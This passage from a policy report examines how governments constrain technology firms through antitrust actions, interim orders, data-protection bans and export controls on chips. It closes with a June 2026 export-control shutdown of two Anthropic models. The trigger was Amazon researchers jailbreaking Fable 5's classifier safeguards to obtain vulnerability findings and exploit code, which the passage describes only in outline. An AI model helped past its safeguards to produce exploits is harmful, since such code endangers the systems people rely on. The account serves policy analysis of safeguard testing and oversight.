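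Judges have also been reluctant to order break-ups. Mehta followed a rule from the Microsoft litigation that a drastic remedy requires strong proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly. He found the proof too weak to justify making Google sell Chrome. A federal judge in Virginia has since refused to break up Google's advertising technology business. The two federal agencies have now lost all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

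### Tools that work faster

Merger review is fast because the law makes the companies wait. In the United States and the EU, companies planning a large merger must notify the authorities and may not complete it during the initial review. After that, the FTC has to ask a court to delay the deal further, but it often doesn't need to win. A long review can be enough to end a deal, because financing expires, share prices move and staff leave.

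The American chip company Nvidia agreed in September 2020 to buy Arm, a British company whose designs run in most smartphones, for $40 billion. British and EU authorities opened in-depth investigations, and the FTC sued in December 2021. The companies abandoned the deal in February 2022, before any court had ruled. The process took 17 months, but the constraint applied from the first day because Nvidia never controlled Arm. It affected only the purchase, and Nvidia went on to become the dominant supplier of chips for AI.

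The Commission can also issue interim measures, which are temporary orders that bind a company during an investigation. It needs to show only that the company appears "at first sight" to have broken the law and that competition urgently needs protection from serious and irreparable harm. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) calls interim measures one of the Commission's most powerful but historically underused tools. Courts suspended a 2001 interim order against the data company IMS Health, and the Commission issued no more until 2019, when it acted against the chip maker Broadcom.

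The Commission's second interim order since the present rules took effect in 2004 concerns AI. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban general-purpose AI assistants other than its own from the business version of WhatsApp. The Commission opened an investigation in December and sent Meta formal objections in February 2026. In March Meta readmitted the rivals but charged a fee that the Commission considered equivalent to a ban. On 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the rivals' free access (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta faces fines of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys.

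Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a service for free that European businesses pay for. Meta appealed in August. The order can last until June 2029.

Six months from investigation to order is quick for competition law but slow compared with AI. At the rate Anthropic reports, the length of the tasks its models can complete nearly triples in that time. The Commission's order was also easy to comply with. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, emphasised in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that Meta only had to return to its earlier practice and did not need to build anything. An order to change how a company trains its models would be much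 harder to write and to check.

Data-protection authorities can act within a day. EU data-protection law lets them ban the processing of personal data without going to court first. On 30 March 2023, the president of Italy's authority, the Garante, signed an urgent order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

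In mid-April, the Garante published its conditions. OpenAI had to explain what data it used for training, let people object to that use and request the correction or deletion of false information about them, and add an age check. It met the main conditions by publishing new notices and an objection form and by asking Italian users to confirm their age. The service returned on 28 April, after four weeks offline. The Garante did not complete its full investigation until December 2024. The suspension affected one product in one country, and OpenAI continued to develop models and serve customers elsewhere.

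### Whether slowness shows weakness

Google kept its exclusive contracts for about five years after the US government sued, which looks like a sign of weak state capacity. Teresa Ribera, the EU competition commissioner, gave the usual defence that investigations take time in a system that respects "the rule of law and rights of defence". But she also conceded that slow action by competition authorities in the past may have let dominant companies become impossible to challenge.

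The Meta case gives limited support to the claim that slow procedures prevent mistakes. If the FTC had split up the company on its own authority in 2020, it would have relied on a market definition that a court later rejected. But Boasberg was judging the market as it stood in 2025, so his ruling does not settle whether the FTC was right when it sued.

Microsoft's case suggests that haste can undermine a remedy. Judge Jackson took two months to order one, and an appeals court overturned it partly because he had not held a proper hearing. Slow procedures also give companies time to plan, and they produce reasons that outsiders can examine. Google knew what the government accused it of for years before it had to change anything, whereas Ant had only a few days. American judges publish their opinions, but the Chinese regulator did not publish its security findings on Didi.

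Still, the need for a fair hearing cannot explain all of the delay. The federal court in Washington began Microsoft's trial five months after the complaint but took almost three years to begin Google's, under the same section of the same law. In the Microsoft case, Judge Jackson limited each side to 12 witnesses, and the appeals court still upheld his central finding. Judges could probably hold trials much sooner without making them unfair.

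The speed of monopoly cases is therefore a poor measure of what Western governments can do. Officials are slow when they must prove disputed facts before a company has to change anything, but they can constrain a company immediately where the law makes it wait or stop while they gather the facts. The Commission's long reluctance to use interim measures also suggests that caution about losing in court can matter as much as a lack of legal power.

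### Whether antitrust could slow AI development

Antitrust is badly suited to slowing AI development, because its purpose is to increase competition. AI companies that plan to compete with Google in search can qualify for its data under Mehta's judgment. The WhatsApp order is meant to help AI companies "innovate, scale up and reach their full potential", in Ribera's words. Neither measure necessarily creates another frontier developer, since a company with a search index or access to WhatsApp users still needs the money for a training cluster. But both encourage competition in AI, and safety is not part of the legal test in either case. The EU deals with the dangers of AI models under a separate law, the AI Act.

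Breaking up a leading developer would probably slow it for a while. Staff would have to divide computers, data and contracts, and a smaller company might be unable to afford the largest training runs. Afterwards, however, two companies could be racing instead of one. Separating a developer from a profitable parent might slow it for longer by cutting off its funding, but would also make the developer more dependent on selling new models quickly. Given the courts' record on break-ups, neither result is likely soon.

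Blocking mergers preserves the number of competitors without restricting their research. It can prevent a leader from acquiring more talent or chips by buying another company, but companies have found ways around formal mergers. In 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and licensed its technology without buying the company.

Competition law could even hinder a slowdown. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals to train smaller models or wait longer between them would restrict what they produce. Such an agreement may be illegal even if the motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition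 itself was too dangerous.

EU law explicitly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, though it did not accuse them of fixing prices. A court might well see an agreement to pause AI development differently, because the carmakers were holding back a technology that protected the public, while AI developers would be holding back one they considered dangerous. EU law permits some restrictive agreements, but only if they improve products or promote progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, and a pause would not easily meet those conditions.

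Antitrust risk depends on how companies cooperate. A company that slows down alone makes no agreement, so Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next one carries little risk. Rivals can usually share methods for testing safety, and American courts would weigh the benefits of a common safety standard against its effect on competition. An agreement to limit computing power or restrict release dates would be much riskier.

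A promise from the Justice Department not to sue would only partly protect companies, because state governments can bring their own cases and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. Congress could pass an exemption for agreements on AI safety. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, but the president must first find that the agreement serves the national defence. Officials used the act during the pandemic to coordinate the supply of medical equipment.

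Companies avoid most of these problems if the government orders them to slow down, because each is then obeying the law rather than making a deal with its rivals. American courts have also long protected companies' right to lobby together for such a law. Employees who want every developer to slow down, and executives such as Amodei who ask for legal speed limits, are therefore asking for something legally safer than a pact among companies.

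## How export controls cut companies off from chips and suppliers

American export law lets officials forbid a shipment immediately, and they rarely have to defend the decision in court. In 2018 the US government used this power to bring a large Chinese company to a standstill in 24 days. In 2025 a government letter about one product cost Nvidia $4.5 billion. Limiting what Chinese companies can build has taken much longer.

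### The legal tools

An export licence requirement means that a product or technology may go to foreign persons only with government permission. The main American statute for goods with both civilian and military uses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The previous statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the controls going by declaring national emergencies (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). The 2018 act has no expiry date. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the intended use, so officials can cut off one company while others keep buying the same product.

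US export controls usually cut companies off through the Entity List, which names people and companies involved, or likely to become involved, in activities contrary to American interests (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company goods that US export rules cover, and officials often start with a presumption of refusal.

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Without it, the controls would not cover much of the chip trade, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American machines, so the US government can forbid TSMC to supply a Chinese company. TSMC complies because it could not run its factories for long without its American suppliers.

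If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A company in California may need a licence to show a design file to its own Chinese engineer, unless the engineer is a permanent resident.

The fastest tool is the "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on a named company, without a public rule. The regulations allow the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to notify a company "individually by specific notice", for example because its goods might be put to military use in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, and that public restrictions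 often follow. The June 2026 order to Anthropic probably had the same legal basis.

### Why a letter works in a day

The law doesn't require public rules on export controls to be slow. The U.S. Code exempts export controls, whether issued as public rules or letters, from the usual duty to publish a draft and invite comments, and from the ordinary route for challenging an agency in court.

Public rules take months because officials have to define a whole category of goods clearly enough for every exporter to apply the rule. They have to agree on technical thresholds and exceptions with other departments and often with allies. They also tend to give companies time to adjust. In a letter to a company, officials can just name a chip. The company already knows where its shipments are going and only has to stop them. Anyone who wilfully ignores the requirement risks up to 20 years in prison.

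In October 2023 the Commerce Department published a rule restricting more of Nvidia's chips, due to take effect in 30 days. Six days later it told Nvidia that the restrictions applied immediately. Chinese customers lost most of the month in which they could have stocked up.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips, shows how slow public rulemaking can be. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but did not formally remove most of it until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For those 18 months, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

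Letters have their own drawbacks. They are secret, and they bind only the companies that receive them, so a competitor can keep selling until it gets one too. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a series of individual decisions can start to work like a rule before anyone has defined one.

### ZTE in 2018

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment with about 75,000 employees, pleaded guilty in March 2017 to illegally sending American technology to Iran. It accepted $1.19 billion in penalties and a seven-year ban on receiving American exports. The Commerce Department suspended the ban on condition that ZTE kept to the settlement. ZTE then told officials that it had disciplined the employees involved, when it had paid 35 of them their full bonuses.

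The department activated the ban on 15 April 2018. ZTE could no longer buy American processors for its phones or American components for its network equipment. On 9 May it told investors that its main operations had ceased.

Four days later President Donald Trump wrote on Twitter that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business quickly, because too many Chinese jobs had been lost. In June, ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept American-chosen compliance monitors for ten years. The department lifted the ban on 13 July, after 89 days. The Senate had voted to restore the ban, but Congress dropped that provision from the final bill.

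The ban worked unusually fast because the penalty was already in place, so officials only had to find that ZTE had broken its promises. ZTE also lacked the stockpiles and alternative suppliers to wait them out, and it agreed to terms that few companies would accept from a court. But Trump was negotiating over trade with China at the time, and the reprieve made it hard to tell whether the United States was enforcing its law or seeking leverage in the negotiations.

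### Huawei from 2019

Huawei, China's largest telecommunications company, was much harder to stop. The Commerce Department put it and 68 affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019, citing its alleged violations of sanctions on Iran. Google stopped supplying its apps for new Huawei phones. But Huawei had stockpiled components, and the department issued temporary licences so that existing networks and phones would keep working. Suppliers also found they could lawfully ship many products made outside the United States. Huawei's revenue still grew by 19% in 2019.

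A year later, in May 2020, the department took the decisive step of extending the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and other companies made with American equipment. In August it closed a gap by covering chips that Huawei bought from other designers. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September, 16 months after the original listing. The May rule had allowed 120 days for orders already in production, and Huawei used that time to stockpile chips.

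Huawei was briefly the world's largest smartphone seller in 2020. It sold its budget phone brand, Honor, that November, and its revenue fell by almost 29% in 2021. It then spent heavily to replace what it had lost. In August 2023 it released a phone whose main processor was made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. By 2024 its revenue was 862 billion yuan, slightly above the 2019 level, and it had become China's main designer of AI chips.

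The listing is still in force. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of an AI conference in Shanghai by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), Chinese officials and companies have been asking the United States to take firms off its lists, but Huawei has accepted its own status as permanent.

### Nvidia's sales to China

The US government restrained Nvidia, an American company, to limit its Chinese customers. Nvidia twice designed weaker chips to comply with the legal limits, and each time officials tightened the limits to cover them.

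| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | A letter requires Nvidia to get licences for its best AI chips, the A100 and H100. Public rules follow in October |
| October 2023 | New rules cover the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had made for China. Nvidia develops the weaker H20 |
| April 2025 | A letter requires licences for the H20 |
| July and August 2025 | The United States agrees to license the H20. Beijing discourages companies from buying it |
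| December 2025 and January 2026 | Trump allows sales of the stronger H200, and the Commerce Department begins to review applications case by case |
| August 2026 | Beijing admits the first H200s |
| November 2026 | Nvidia says that it has stopped shipping them |

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had made large quantities of the chip for China and had few other buyers for it, so it took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It also could not ship $2.5 billion of orders that quarter. Its total revenue still rose by 69% from a year earlier because demand elsewhere was strong. The licence requirement closed one market to Nvidia but did not slow its development of new chips.

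Three months later the US government reversed its decision. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 in exchange for licences. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, which it denied, and were urging companies to buy domestic products. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, so withdrawing the US restriction did not bring back its Chinese customers.

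The H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, went through a similar cycle. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The chips had to travel from Taiwan through the United States, where Nvidia owed a 25% tariff on them. A plausible reason for the detour is that the US Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports but allows tariffs on imports.

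Beijing now limited imports of H200 chips by approving them case by case, and it let ByteDance and Tencent bring in their first H200s in August 2026, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American licence apparently covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 were being held in Hong Kong pending approval to enter the mainland.

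Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its forecasts. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

### Why capability changes more slowly than trade

An export ban stops deliveries but doesn't affect the chips a company already owns, and it gives the company a strong reason to look for chips elsewhere. Chinese companies have relied on stockpiles, smuggling, rented compute and domestic chips.

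#### Stockpiles and smuggling

Stockpiles can delay the effect of a ban by years. In December 2024, the United States restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that supply AI chips with data quickly. Huawei had bought large amounts from Samsung before then and smuggled in more afterwards. The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. It estimates that about 510,000 of them, or a third, will use stockpiled or smuggled memory, while half will use slower memory and only 240,000 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI assumes that the old stock will run out in 2026, so the ban may not have its full effect until two years after it began.

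Huawei also got round the ban on using TSMC. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading AI chip in 2025, found processors made by TSMC, which had supplied such processors to another Chinese company before cutting it off. Smugglers also bring finished chips into China. Nobody can measure this trade precisely, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, most likely 140,000.

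#### Rented compute

A Chinese company can also train a model in a data centre abroad without importing any chips. For years the controls covered chip sales but not most rentals. Graylin and colleagues found that in July 2026 Chinese developers still did most of their frontier training through partners outside China, on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips.

The US government tried to close this route on 19 November 2026. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply AI chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training cluster uses. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,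 with an exception for many American buyers.

BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies using remote access to escape existing controls. It took effect the day it was published, and BIS is taking comments afterwards, so a public rule can start quickly once officials have agreed on it. Enforcing this rule will be harder. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government cannot know how much compute Chinese companies rent unless cloud providers have to identify their customers. A data centre operator can see that a customer is using thousands of chips, but the customer may be a shell company in Singapore with an owner in Shenzhen.

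#### Domestic chips

Huawei's chips are improving, but from a low base. Its most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, according to Epoch AI. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. Huawei's total output for 2026 should equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million expected for Nvidia.

The clearest example of this is Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site had the computing capacity of 81,000 H100 chips, about 7%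 of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Their estimate is rough, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Most of Horinger's chips are 910Cs, the model in which the teardown found TSMC processors and Korean memory. One of China's most impressive domestic data centres may therefore depend on foreign parts for much of its capacity.

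### Did the controls slow Chinese AI or speed up self-reliance?

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the controls are about AI and the compute it requires, more than about semiconductors as such. By that standard, what matters is how much compute Chinese developers can get, and they complain that it is too little. TIME reports that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". David Feith, a former National Security Council official who supports keeping the controls, told the Senate Banking Committee that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent had made similar statements (Feith 2026). These companies have some reason to exaggerate, since they want the controls lifted, but admitting a shortage also makes them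 look weak to investors and customers.

There is also some direct evidence of delay. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, attributes a delay in training one of DeepSeek's models to the use of Huawei chips. Chinese engineers told Graylin and colleagues that adapting models to domestic chips takes up a lot of their time.

The best evidence that the controls work comes from chipmaking machines. According to the American Action Forum, the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan to keep the most advanced equipment out of China. A company can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in a suitcase, but a modern lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running. Epoch AI expects SMIC to be unable to make chips denser than the 5-nanometre class before 2030, while TSMC moves several steps further. It also expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four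 years behind Nvidia's for the rest of the decade.

Critics of the controls answer that scarcity has made Chinese companies better at using the chips they have. Brookings describes Chinese developers' focus on efficient models and Beijing's drive to produce nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home. Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to be used for training, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's report that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. The best Chinese models are only months behind American ones, a much smaller gap than in chips.

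CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, written in the week of the H20 ban, said that such measures might buy time but were not a strategy. Graylin reaches a similar view from the Chinese side. He thinks the controls hamper developers, who cannot easily avoid them at the frontier. But he also thinks Chinese companies have now organised their work around the shortage, so tightening the controls further would achieve less.

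China's drive for self-reliance in chips began before the controls. Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made chips a priority of its industrial plan in 2015, years before it lost access to any AI chip. Private companies changed their behaviour after ZTE and Huawei. Until then, a Chinese phone maker had little reason to buy a worse chip from a domestic supplier. After 2018, it had to consider that Washington might cut off its American supplier overnight, and Chinese chipmakers gained customers that subsidies alone had not brought them.

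The H200s in Hong Kong help to separate the two effects. They have about two-thirds of the computing power of all the AI chips that Huawei will make in 2026, and more than seven times that of Horinger. Chinese companies want them, which suggests that domestic chips are not yet good or plentiful enough. Beijing is holding them back even though this hurts its own developers. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than its factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. This estimate is a good argument against selling the chips if the aim is to limit China's computing power, and it also shows how much computing power Beijing is willing to give up to protect its own industry.

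The export controls have almost certainly reduced the compute available to Chinese developers, and they have probably strengthened the industry that may eventually replace American suppliers. It is much less clear how much they have delayed Chinese models, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them, and some of the gap in data centres has other causes. Brookings cites limited capital as well as limited compute, and American companies have spent very large sums on construction.

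The shortage may also make AI models less safe. Several people in Chinese AI told Graylin that developers short of chips have fewer to spare for testing their models. They had an interest in saying this, because they were arguing for looser controls. Still, a company with too few chips has to choose between testing one model and training the next, and Graylin found that Chinese developers mostly treat safety as a matter of complying with the rules.

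Repeated use has weakened the threat of export controls. In 2018 ZTE replaced its entire board to get its American suppliers back. Eight years later, Chinese officials and companies still request removal from American blacklists more often than any other favour, but Huawei no longer asks for it. Washington has little left to offer Huawei and can take away little beyond the foreign parts that the company still manages to obtain.

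## The 18-day shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, the kind it had used to stop Nvidia's sales of H20 chips. That night, Anthropic withdrew two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all users worldwide. The department lifted its controls 18 days later. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in public use.

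### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of companies that defend networks or run important infrastructure. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked users' requests to Fable and passed those about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

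A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a class of dangerous abilities. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Fable and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said at the time that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks completely.

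On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

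Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified "national security threat". Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable. Much like Didi in China, Anthropic resisted informal pressure and then obeyed a formal order within hours.

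The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the requirement would last until further notice and explained how to apply for a licence. He also threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed.

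Under the directive's terms, Americans could have kept using both models. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable them for all customers to be sure of complying. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Its other models stayed online. The threat of prosecution is enough to explain Anthropic's decision. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks in passing that shutting down access may also have served a political purpose, but gives no reason.

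### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington over the weekend. On Monday 15 June they met government researchers at the Commerce Department, but the talks ended with the controls still in place, as *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reported. The two sides then talked daily.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Fable remained blocked. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

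The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Export officials normally approve shipments and recipients, so his wording suggests he saw the process as approving a product.

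Anthropic's one technical change was to train a new classifier to detect the technique that Amazon had reported. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts the classifier's success rate at over 99%. As a side effect, Fable now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The company's promises were broader:

- It will give the government earlier access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release.
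- It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the fixes.
- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and supply compute for government testing.
- It will work with officials and other developers on a voluntary security standard.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily someone could find the technique. Without a common scale, a company and a government can agree on what a model did but disagree about whether it matters, which is roughly what happened in June.

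Anthropic's promises seem to have mattered as much as the classifier. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The promises have no evident legal force, but the department could send another letter if Anthropic broke them.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI "czar", gave the administration's version on X the day after the order. He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted model. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and Amodei refused. The administration then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. IAPP's *The global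 implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Officials also said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered's summary of Politico's report.

Other officials complained about Anthropic's attitude. One told Fox Business that Anthropic had said Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic replied that there was no retreat, its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and they never refused to fix anything.

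The government may have had another motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Nobody has publicly explained the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it with the company.

Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and that the vulnerabilities it revealed were minor and already known. When it later repeated Amazon's test on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit. If these results are right, attackers with access to the other models could still do the same things after Fable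 was withdrawn.

These tests are Anthropic's own, but some outsiders agreed with its conclusion. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. The researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending a system ask every day.

On 14 June more than 100 security experts and executives published an open letter calling for the controls to be lifted. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised it. The signatories argued that models like Mythos are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the jailbreak had only allowed Fable to review code for security, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. AP's *Cybersecurity Execs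 Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026) reported that they also thought the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. Defenders would comply and lose the tool, while attackers would switch to another.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on how dangerous the jailbreak was. The administration never released a technical case, and the way the dispute ended is hard to reconcile with a grave threat. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon's technique had opened up all of Mythos's hacking abilities. If it had, a classifier aimed at that one technique would have been a weak reason to restore Fable worldwide. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

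Officials had a better case for caution on the day itself. One of Anthropic's own investors had warned them about Fable, and Anthropic had called the model's unrestricted version the strongest in the world at cybersecurity. British testers had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Withdrawing Fable for a weekend while both sides studied the report would have harmed Anthropic far less than the 18-day shutdown did. But it is also understandable that Anthropic would refuse to withdraw a product within 90 minutes when, by its account, nobody would tell it what was wrong.

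### Was using the model an "export"?

The government kept its letter secret, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The letter cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations concerns goods and technology for military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The essay calls this an odd choice because the order covered foreigners of every nationality and identified no military-intelligence use. The second provision, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits a frontier model much better, but it doesn't settle whether letting somebody use the model is an export.

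The law is clearest for model weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself", so if the government placed them under export controls, sending them abroad or giving them to a foreign engineer in California would probably require a licence. But customers never receive the weights, because the models run on servers that Anthropic controls. A rule about weights would therefore have applied to some of Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly any of its users.

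To restrict ordinary use by foreign nationals inside the United States, the department had to treat that use as a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, the department had explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The Harvard essay concludes that calling a chat with Fable a release of Fable is "a considerable stretch".

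The department could answer that using a model can reveal its technology through distillation, in which a rival laboratory sends the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this.

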